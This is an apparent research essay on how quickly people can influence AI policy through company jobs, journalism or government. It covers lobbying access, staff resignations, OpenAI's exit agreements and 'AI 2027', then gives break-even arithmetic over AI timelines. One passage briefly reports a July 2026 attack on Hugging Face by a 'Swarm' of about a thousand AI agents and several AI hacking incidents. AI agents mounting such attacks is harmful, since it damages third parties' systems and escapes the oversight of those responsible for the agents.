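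Companies can also weaken a framework. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, 29 months after first publishing its policy, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

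For someone with a short timeline, how soon a policy has influence matters more than the final law. A person who helped write Anthropic's policy in 2023 affected one company at once, its main rivals within eight months, and every large developer in California after more than two years. If transformative AI is a year away, only the first of these effects is likely to come in time.

### Who gets the meetings

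Companies get far more meetings with officials than other outsiders do, so their policy staff have more chances to be heard. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 senior-level European Commission meetings on AI in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, including ten for Google alone. Civil society groups had 12 and academics had one.

The count measures who was heard, not who got their way. That December, EU negotiators kept the binding duties for general-purpose models that Mistral and other start-ups had lobbied against. The count also groups together, as "industry", companies that wanted different things from the AI Act. Still, a newcomer at a large technology company would probably have sat in on more of these meetings than the director of a small nonprofit.

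AI companies also hire former government officials. In 2025 Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the chip export controls at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, calls such hiring another tool for getting what the industry wants, from lax regulation to lucrative contracts.

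Former officials also know how agencies make decisions, which can help a company comply with rules as well as resist them. But contacts from a Democratic administration are less useful under a Republican one. Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at CAISI because of his ties to Anthropic, so past ties can hurt people moving from the company to the government as well as those moving the other way. Anthropic's former Biden officials may be more useful to it from January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

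Companies also have access to government because of what they know. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, by testing unreleased models, that some of the encryption used across the internet has mathematical flaws. They told the US government before they told the public. Their joint statement of 5 December 2026 describes "close consultation on what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026).

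On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, were the first to announce that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The public learned which companies three days later, and neither the government nor the companies have named the algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warns that knowledge of such flaws is becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult.

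The secrecy may well be justified, since publishing the methods would help attackers. But it meant that the two companies could discuss the timing and content of a national security announcement while independent cryptographers did not know about it. Even a senator's AI adviser may have found out on 2 December with everyone else.

The companies did not control the message, however. The agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, but on the same day the NSA issued a separate notice calling the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the conflicting warnings rattled markets, and the companies and the administration then coordinated their statements to calm people. It is not public who conducted the talks for the companies. Security researchers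 and lawyers must have done much of the work, so the case is better evidence of what companies can do than of what one policy employee can.

The companies also used the statement to make a policy argument, citing a prominent cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That may be true, but it is also the view a company would cite if it wanted to avoid limits on research.

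Access to the government does not guarantee protection from it. Anthropic's lobbyists and former officials did not prevent the export controls on its newest models in June.

### What an employer can prevent

Policy staff speak for a business that needs revenue. An employee who privately supports a bill may have to argue for weakening it because executives have decided to oppose it. Officials know this, so they may discount what company staff tell them, much as state legislators seem to have discounted a college lobbyist's request for money for the college.

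Some employees disagree with their companies in public. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. Public dissent is easier for a researcher than for a lobbyist, whose personal opinion could undermine the company's position in a negotiation.

Employers can also limit what staff publish. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI for six years, left in October 2024 partly because the company's review of publications made it hard to write about everything he thought important. He later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. OpenAI also used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after the news site Vox reported it.

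Staff can also lose their jobs over confidential information. In early October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees, whom the *Wall Street Journal* had described as safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, accepted that such researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets but argued that the company needed to say what kind of information was involved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

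SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they work in safety roles. An employee who writes a safety framework might qualify, but a government affairs manager who learns that the company has misled a legislator probably would not.

### The resignations of September and October 2026

Two employees who left that autumn thought that working inside was no longer enough. The first, Jacob Coxon, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had convinced themselves that they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful.

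Neither company replied immediately to the Associated Press. Not long before, Anthropic had promised to put safety ahead of speed where they conflict.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is good evidence of how some insiders see the incentives, but not that Anthropic broke a particular promise.

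Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He is still trying to influence the companies through METR, which examines their systems and sometimes gets access to their internal data.

Before leaving OpenAI, David Robinson led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, 爱范儿 reports. On 3 October, after three and a half years at the company, he argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI was moving too fast to be careful. He wrote that its approach of finding problems by trial and error and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).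 He wanted the kind of rigour expected of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson had about as much influence over a company's written rules as a policy employee can expect. He still concluded that the rules were not the main problem, because people under pressure to launch will follow even good rules badly. His conclusion is a serious objection to the argument for working at a company. An outsider who considers the rules a success may not see how little time staff have to apply them before the next release.

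### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he concedes that these employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough, since it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. He also rejects the claim that each company must win the race because its rivals would be worse.

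Researchers who move could join LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit Bengio founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that it lacks time and people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to move, though he has also been warning about the danger for several years.

Bengio does not expect governments to regulate AI sufficiently in time, a premise that could support the opposite conclusion. If he is right, the companies' own rules may be the only ones in force when the most dangerous systems arrive, so it matters a great deal who writes them. Someone who resigns in October 2026 has no say over the safeguards for a model that the company trains in 2027.

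The best case for staying also depends on who would take the job next. If a company replaces a cautious employee with an equally able one who worries less, it works just as fast but less carefully. Bengio's plan works if enough scarce researchers leave to slow the companies down. Policy staff are easier to replace, and a company can train a model without them, so his argument for leaving applies much less to them. It still applies somewhat, because respected policy staff can make a company look more responsible than it is.

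Staff who remain can also act together. 80,000 Hours notes that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 that halted the company's work on AI for military targeting. More recently, OpenAI employees pressed the company to strengthen its language against domestic surveillance. But Google has since agreed to let the US government use its models for "all lawful purposes", and experts think OpenAI's contract still leaves the government considerable room for surveillance. Employees can also use their leverage against caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days.

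Employees can sometimes speak out without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also supported Coxon, in a personal capacity. Nolan considers this support from current employees the main difference from earlier resignations. Both men were senior researchers at a company that already talks openly about extinction, so a junior lobbyist elsewhere may not have the same freedom.

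On a timeline of one or two years, someone who already helps write a company's safety rules has a strong reason to stay if executives sometimes accept changes that cost money or delay a launch. The reason is weaker for someone whose main job is lobbying against rules they personally support. A newcomer also has to get hired and earn executives' trust, which may take long enough to remove most of the job's advantage in speed.

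People who stay can still resign later, but they may keep putting it off. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. An employee can guard against this by writing down which decisions would make them leave, such as a launch that breaks the company's framework, and giving the list to a friend outside the company.

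## How quickly can journalists and public writers change a decision?

A reporter can publish a story within days of learning something, without a government post or a legislator's support. It is harder to tell whether the story changes anything, because outlets mostly cover subjects that people already care about. To address this problem, the political scientists Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White randomized when certain stories ran in an experiment published in 2017. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main trials.

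For each trial, the researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration or climate. Two to five outlets agreed on a specific subject within it, and each planned an article. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for the articles to run. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016, comparing how many Twitter posts discussed the policy area in each week.

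The number of posts rose by 19.4%, or about 4,400, on the first day. Over the week the articles produced about 13,200 extra posts, or 62.7% of an average day's volume and 10.4% of a week's. By the sixth day the effect was close to zero. The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles.

This is strong evidence that a few small outlets can quickly get people talking. But the experiment measured only discussion, so it can't show that any official acted differently. The trials also excluded breaking news and mostly fell in quiet weeks, so the effect could be quite different just after an AI company has lost control of a model.

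News stories also seem to change people's knowledge more than their policy preferences. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 15,000 participants, run with Focus Online, a large German news site. The researchers randomly assigned people to true or false stories on crime, the economy, the environment or gender equity. Which version people saw had a large effect on their factual knowledge but almost none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. A single investigation therefore probably won't make readers demand a new law.

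### OpenAI's exit agreements

Journalists have got the fastest results from stories that embarrassed a company in front of people it depended on. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, had already said publicly that he gave up his equity rather than sign.

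OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied only, "This statement reflects reality," according to Vox (2024). Little more than a day after the article appeared, Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the clause existed and said the company was changing it. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports him saying that OpenAI had never used the clause and he had not known about it. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

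On 22 May Piper published a second article, based on company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back equity. The next day OpenAI began telling former employees that it had released them from the promise not to criticise it. *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises doubt about whether everyone got this message, since people still bound by the agreement could not say so. Piper responded to such doubts by saying she was quite confident OpenAI had widely retracted the contract.

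The reversal took six days, less time than any of the campaigns for new laws. It changed a contract rather than a safety practice, but it made it easier for former staff to speak. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the company. Senator Chuck Grassley didn't introduce a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers until May 2025, a year after Piper's articles, and California's protections became law that September. The articles probably contributed to both, though California legislators had been working on whistleblower protections before Piper published.

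Meta reacted even faster in August 2025. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters asked the company about an internal document that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage before he published. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the article appeared, but took about 11 weeks to introduce a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

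### How far *AI 2027* reached

Public writers can also reach senior officials without exposing a secret. Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In their scenario, an American company automates its research while racing a Chinese rival. It has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it does not. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast on 15 May (Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

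Vice President JD Vance appeared on the same podcast within a week. RealClearReligion's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), which listed the conversation on 21 May, describes it as mainly about deportations, tariffs and his faith. But Vance also told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." A scenario from a small nonprofit therefore reached the vice president within seven weeks, sooner than most people could get a federal job.

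Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. In *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critic argues that the scenario completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously, and that readers mostly took it as a warning about competition with China. A commenter replies that Vance not dismissing the idea was a considerable achievement, since American officials had been thinking about that competition for more than a decade.

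The commenter has a point about how far Vance had moved. Three months earlier, in Paris, he had said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But no public evidence connects his reading of the scenario to a government decision. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from its AI institute's name. The AI Action Plan that July did recommend testing models for national security risks, but its drafters had many other reasons to include that. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's AI safety efforts.

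The White House moved towards reviewing new models in May 2026 in reaction to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials could see what Mythos could do to software, which is more persuasive than a forecast. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called this a familiar pattern, in which a laboratory produces a frighteningly powerful model and officials scramble to respond.

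*AI 2027* may have had more influence in Congress. At a House committee hearing in June 2025, less than three months after the scenario came out, lawmakers showed an understanding of AGI that, according to Transformer, would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. AI companies' predictions and that day's testimony may also have influenced the lawmakers.

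The title *AI 2027* also caused trouble later. In November 2025, the writers added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan reacted angrily after Kokotajlo's timeline slipped. Marcus had criticised the scenario from the start, so he was not a neutral observer. Still, a writer who gets attention with a specific date risks losing officials' trust if the date moves.

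Kokotajlo still had an audience on 30 September 2026, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. He put the chance that companies automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). By then, almost 18 months after he published *AI 2027*, Congress had not passed a law on the danger it described.

### Incidents and undisclosed policy in 2026

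Kokotajlo's testimony drew on one of the year's most alarming AI incidents, the July attack on Hugging Face by a self-styled "Swarm" of about a thousand AI agents. He testified at a Senate hearing less than three months after the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations before the hearing, and lawmakers from both parties proposed safety measures in September. None of those proposals had become law by early December.

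It is difficult to separate the effect of the reporting from that of the incidents themselves, some of which companies revealed first. In September, for example, CBS News carried a report that Anthropic had disclosed another AI hacking incident, the fourth of its kind. Reporters could explain such incidents and ask what the government was doing about them, but they depended on the companies for many of the facts.

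Reporters play a more independent role when officials keep a policy secret. In early May 2026, four *New York Times* journalists, citing unnamed officials, reported that the White House was discussing a formal review of new AI models. Trump signed the resulting order on 2 June, so the article gave people outside government about four weeks' notice that a decision was coming. That is enough time to send a letter or brief an official, but hardly enough to start a campaign.

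After Politico published the draft on 22 May, outsiders could also object to its exact wording, but there is little sign that public objections changed it. The private phone calls to Trump the day before had more effect.

Publicity did even less to make the White House release the testing framework that followed. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished. Two days later, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. After five weeks of press coverage, the White House had still not published the framework.

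### Why exposure works quickly in some cases

Altman could change an employment contract without new legislation, and the people most upset by the contract were employees OpenAI needed. The company was worth about $80 billion and its staff often held most of their pay in equity, so they had good reason to ask whether their shares were safe. Meta's managers could just as easily delete a paragraph that no company would want to defend in public. Neither company gave up much money by backing down.

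Public criticism can fail even when one person could reverse the decision. The White House could have released the testing framework with a single instruction, but it had much less to fear from refusing. The people who complained were mostly researchers, smaller companies and campaigners, and officials could say that security required secrecy. An administration has little reason to give in to critics it expects to be angry whatever it does.

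New laws are slow for a different reason, which is that no senator can pass one alone. A senator embarrassed by an article can hold a hearing within weeks or introduce a bill within months, as Hawley did, but by the time a committee votes, most readers have lost interest and the companies' lobbyists have had time to influence the details. Publicity is therefore better for undoing a decision than for creating a new law. On a one-year timeline, a journalist will probably do the most good by looking for decisions that a named person can undo, such as a contract clause, an exemption from a safety test or a plan to release a model early.

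The known cases make changing a company's decision through journalism look easier than it is. Vox's articles are famous because they worked, and nobody keeps a list of accurate AI investigations that companies ignored.

### Reporters do not choose what happens next

Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* mainly to help workers in Chicago's stockyards, but Congress responded with laws on meat. AI reporters also risk prompting a policy they didn't want. According to a Platformer column, critics fear that the Trump administration could use reviews of new models for censorship, for example by blocking those it considers "woke". A journalist can show that a model is dangerous but can't make officials choose a sensible remedy, and may not be allowed to argue for one.

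News organisations generally forbid their reporters to lobby, donate to candidates or campaign on subjects they cover. They also try to stop outsiders from choosing their stories. According to Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation*, letting academics set topics and publication dates went against the ethics code of any reputable outlet. King and colleagues needed nearly five years to build trust and negotiate agreements with the outlets. Their study design let journalists choose the specific subject and write the articles as they liked.

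Columnists and newsletter writers have more freedom than news reporters to argue for a policy. Dean Ball used his newsletter to argue for particular policies before he joined the White House. Casey Newton, Platformer's founder, welcomed the administration's new concern about safety and disclosed in the same column that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Readers can allow for that connection, but some officials will still use it to dismiss the argument. Someone who mainly wants to pass one particular law would probably be happier, and more useful, at an advocacy group than on a news desk.

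### How long it takes to build a beat

Piper had been writing about AI for Vox since 2018, so the six days in May 2024 followed more than five years of work. Her sources had to trust her because they could lose a fortune by sharing documents with her. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and had been publishing detailed AI forecasts since 2021. A newcomer can't learn much from either case about what they could do in their first year.

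Training programmes shorten the wait somewhat. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs a fellowship of about a year that combines AI training with a newsroom placement of around nine months. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Fellowships last ten months and are for working journalists. Fellows can publish during these programmes, so a new reporter could have a first useful story within a few months of starting. Investigations that depend on confidential sources usually take longer.

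These programmes recruit in rounds, and someone who starts a year-long fellowship in mid-2027 will finish in mid-2028. That is later than Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers. Someone who already understands AI and knows people at the companies can start sooner by writing a newsletter, though finding readers also takes time.

The quickest way to contribute to journalism is to be a source. An employee with evidence that their company broke a safety promise needs no training and can take the evidence this week to a reporter who already covers the company. The employee would run a considerable risk, because SB 53 protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who go to the press.

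## How long must the timeline be before joining government pays more?

People who join government usually start to affect decisions later than people who work from outside, but they may have more influence each year once they start. Whether this makes up for the lost time depends on how long the important decisions stay open. Simple arithmetic gives a rough break-even point and shows which assumptions matter most.

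### The break-even point

Let T be the number of years until the important decisions close. Each route has a payoff delay of d years and an average yearly influence of v, which is the chance of holding a useful position multiplied by the influence a person has there. By the time the decisions close, someone on that route has had a total influence of

v × (T − d)

or none at all if T is shorter than d.

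All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a newcomer has a 40% chance of a useful government job with 3 units of influence a year, and a 60% chance of a useful outside job with 1 unit. Then v is 1.2 inside and 0.6 outside. Suppose also that the inside route takes 2.5 years to pay off and the outside route takes half a year. The totals are equal when

1.2 × (T − 2.5) = 0.6 × (T − 0.5)

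which gives T = 4.5 years. For someone choosing in December 2026, that is the middle of 2031. The outside route yields more if the decisions close before then, and the inside route yields more if they close later.

| Decisions close after | Outside, 0.5-year delay | Government, 2.5-year delay | Government through a fellowship, 1-year delay | Government, 2.5-year delay, post lasts 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
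| 1 year | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 years | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 4.5 years | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 years | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.8 |

A fellowship that cuts the inside delay to one year moves the break-even point to 1.5 years, or mid-2028. A more powerful job helps much less. Even if the government job carried three times as much influence, the break-even point would fall only to 2.9 years, because that influence starts only when the job does.

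The break-even point also depends heavily on the chance of getting the job. If that chance falls from 40% to 30%, the break-even point rises to 6.5 years. At 20%, the two routes offer the same yearly influence, so the inside route never catches up. If an outsider needs 1.5 years to get policymakers to listen, the break-even point falls to 3.5 years.

These totals assume that people keep their government posts, but many officials who worked on AI left within about a year. If the post lasts 1.5 years and leads to nothing further, the official's total stops at 1.8. The outsider reaches 1.8 after 3.5 years, when the official has reached only 1.2, so the official never overtakes the outsider. A fellow who starts after one year and leaves 18 months later does better than the official, but is ahead of the outsider only if the decisions close between 1.5 and 3.5 years from now.

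If influence is steady and the timeline is short, the arithmetic supports the claim that outsiders can shape policy sooner. On longer timelines, it supports joining government, but only for people who can stay there.

### If a single decision matters most

Influence may not build up steadily. 80,000 Hours thinks the most pivotal policy moments will probably come when companies first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures. Suppose there is one such moment, and influence depends only on being in place when it comes.

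In this case, an official who arrives after 2.5 years and stays has twice an outsider's expected influence on any later decision, so the break-even point falls from 4.5 years to 2.5, or to one year with a fellowship. This supports the claim that only people in office can act, and supports it more strongly if outsiders have no influence at all on the day of the decision. But an official who leaves after 18 months helps only if the decision comes between 2.5 and four years from now.

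The steady version can badly underestimate a short stint in government. Dean Ball spent four months in the White House, and Statecraft, a newsletter that interviews people who have left government, describes him as the organising author of the AI Action Plan. Few outsiders achieve that much in eight months. Yet at 1.2 units a year, Ball's four months would be worth 0.4 units, the same as eight months of work by the average outsider in this example.

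Ball joined when the plan's deadline was already public. The inside route loses this advantage if nobody knows when the decision will come. Suppose the decision is equally likely to come on any day in the next five years. The official who starts after 2.5 years and stays has a 50% chance of being in government when it comes, worth 0.6, while the outsider has a 90% chance of being active then, worth 0.54. These values are the steady totals divided by five, so the break-even point is again 4.5 years. An official who stays only 18 months has a 30% chance, worth 0.36.

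The single-moment argument therefore works best for people who can predict the date, or who can get a post they are likely to keep. The date can also be too close for a new job search. If Congress takes up a strong AI bill in the first months of 2027, as Shakeel Hashim of Transformer expects, hardly anyone who starts looking now will have a job in time, inside government or outside it.

### Which date should people plan for?

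Forecasts of advanced AI give very different values for T. The simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of an automated AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it comes this century, with a 25% chance by 2039. If T is one year, only the outside route yields anything, but if T is 23 years, the inside route yields almost twice as much as the outside route.

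The panel's date is probably too late for this purpose. It is the year in which most panellists will agree that such a system exists, and governments may have made the main decisions long before that. The experts also seem to have underestimated recent progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed.

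The arrival of the automated researcher may be too early a date to use, however, because people will still make important decisions afterwards. *Timelines to what?*, an essay published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that people should ask when the most important decisions will be made and spread their answer over many years. It cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. He expects the decisions to come later, with 15% of their importance falling before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. His forecasts appear to date from spring 2026, so he may have moved them earlier since METR's November report.

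Uncertainty about T helps the inside route. Suppose the decisions are equally likely to close after two years or after seven. The average is 4.5 years, the break-even point, but the inside route yields 2.7 on average and the outside route 2.4. The inside route yields nothing in the two-year case, but its gain in the seven-year case more than makes up for that.

Coefficient Giving compares a similar pair of options: starting an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first taking a two-year master's degree. In its example, the degree makes the person 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it makes no difference. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options have equal impact, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the impact. The degree is slightly better when the calculation uses a range of arrival dates, and more clearly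 better when it uses Greenblatt's estimates of when decisions matter.

The answer reverses once the essay allows for *leverage*, meaning how much difference one person's work makes on each timeline. Compared with work in 2029–2036, the essay counts work before 2029 three times as heavily and work after 2036 a third as heavily. The period before 2029 then has about 44% of the total weight, and the student would spend all of it in class. The essay concludes that it is better to start work immediately, even if the student would be less effective without the training.

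According to the essay, these multipliers may be totally wrong, since they come from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. But the multiplier doesn't have to be anywhere near three for the degree to be the worse choice. On Greenblatt's figures, it is worse if work before 2029 counts just over 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. A slow route into government has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since junior staff have at least some influence while they learn.

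### Does work count for more on short timelines?

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects the arguments for planning around short timelines and for planning around long ones. If the crucial period comes soon, few people will have time to work on AI safety, so each of them matters more. They can also plan better, because they know which companies and politicians will be involved. If timelines are longer, junior people have time to become senior, and slow projects such as international agreements have time to succeed. People who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept safety rules have another reason to prepare for a later date.

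The answer also depends on how likely disaster seems. Someone who thinks it unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from unusually short timelines, and should focus on those. But if they think disaster is nearly certain, they may reason that people will survive only if they have longer to prepare, and so plan for a longer timeline.

Delaney thinks the arguments for short timelines are a bit stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That rule can favor either route, depending on the forecast. Greenblatt's forecast puts the date around the start of 2029, well short of the 4.5 years at which the two routes break even. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), gives a median of 2038 and about a 20% chance within five years, so his 30th percentile is probably around 2033,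 by which time the inside route is ahead.

Forethought disagrees that short timelines obviously deserve more weight, because the community working on these problems has grown by 10–25% a year and so could do much more by 2035. In the example with two equally likely dates, the outside route is better if influence in the short case counts more than 1.7 times as much as in the long one. If preventing an AI takeover is worth more on the later date, as Forethought estimates, that threshold rises to between 2.2 and 2.5, which is still below Coefficient Giving's multiplier of three.

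Forethought's figures are also fragile. Its two estimators write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines ahead. More usefully, they find that the answer depends on what a person has to offer and what they work on. For preventing AI takeover, Forethought thinks direct work has the most leverage near the short end of a two-to-ten-year range, and money has the most near the long end. Someone mainly concerned with what happens if people avoid a takeover, including whether anyone uses AI to stage a coup, should plan for ten years or more.

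Ord defends slow projects, including working one's way up in government. A book takes about five years to have an effect, but on his forecast the risk that AI arrives first reduces its expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

Greenblatt replied in a comment that most people should still focus on short timelines. He thinks such work usually stays useful if AI takes longer, whereas work designed for a distant date is less useful if AI comes early. That seems right for knowledge of current companies and models, but less clearly so for relationships with officials, many of whom will have left by 2035.

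80,000 Hours offers advice for people who expect the key decisions in three to five years, a range that includes the break-even point between an ordinary government career and outside work. At three years, the ordinary career yields 0.6 in the example, outside work 1.5 and a fellowship 2.4. At five years, the ordinary career is slightly ahead of outside work, by 3.0 to 2.7. The fellowships, short degrees and congressional jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends all shorten the delay, which matters most on these timelines. The numbers support its advice to find a fast route into government much more strongly than they would support taking any available route.

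### Four people with the same forecast

People who agree about AI can still have good reasons to choose different routes, because they face different delays and have different chances of getting a government job. The table uses the same yearly influence as the first example, except for the non-citizen, whose lower chance of a government job reduces v to 0.3.

| Person | Outside delay | Government delay | Government leads if decisions close after |
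|---|---|---|---|
| Student graduating in mid-2027 | 1 year | 3.5 years | 6 years |
| Mid-career engineer with a fellowship | 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| Former congressional staffer | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Non-citizen | 6 months | 2.5 years | Never |

The **student** has the weakest case for government on a short timeline. They would have to finish their degree and then spend up to three years working up from an internship. Delaney argues that the youngest people should plan for longer timelines even if they hold the same forecasts as senior officials, since they will have more influence later. That is good advice for someone unsure when AI will arrive, but a student confident it will arrive in 2027 or 2028 would do better to help an existing campaign now. 80,000 Hours notes that advocacy groups take part-time volunteers.

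Further study lengthens the delay. 80,000 Hours says a doctorate can take more than six years and generally isn't worth it for a policy career, except for people who have already started one or want a research-heavy job. For the student, six more years of study would take up all the time before the break-even point.

The **engineer** already has knowledge that governments lack. Technical expertise matters more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, and often few experts are present when a technical subject comes up. Engineers still have to learn some policy, and TechCongress (2025) advises them to choose one area and learn it well, because congressional offices, agencies and think tanks rely on people who can explain new developments in a particular subject.

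An engineer who misses an application round and starts nine months later breaks even after three years instead of 1.5. If the engineer already works at an AI company and expects the key decisions within a year, no fellowship is likely to start in time. Delaney thinks policy work inside AI developers is one of the few kinds that can matter on very short timelines.

For the **former staffer**, delay hardly matters. They could return to Congress in early 2027, when Democrats will be hiring, or join an advocacy group almost immediately. Advocacy groups often want people who have been on the congressional side of meetings about a bill, and 80,000 Hours considers staff experience the most valuable preparation for the work. The choice depends on where they would have more influence. A Democrat with a good chance of a committee job should probably take it. A Republican would return to the minority,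 and might do more from outside by persuading former colleagues to support a bill that needs votes from both parties.

Non-citizens can rarely join the government in Washington. Agencies may hire them only in limited cases, according to Go Government's *International Students, Permanent Residents, Undocumented Students*. Harvard Law School lists some exceptions to the restriction on paid federal jobs, including green card holders who have applied for citizenship and staff who work outside the continental United States. But it adds that agencies will prefer a citizen unless the applicant has a rare talent or skill. If the chance of a useful post is 10% rather than 40%, joining government yields less expected influence each year than outside work and starts later, so it cannot catch up.

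A non-citizen may have better prospects at home. For example, a British machine learning researcher could apply to the AI Security Institute and face a much shorter delay. Delaney thinks policy in middle powers (countries with less influence over AI than the United States or China) matters more on medium and longer timelines. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 might therefore still do more at a Washington think tank.

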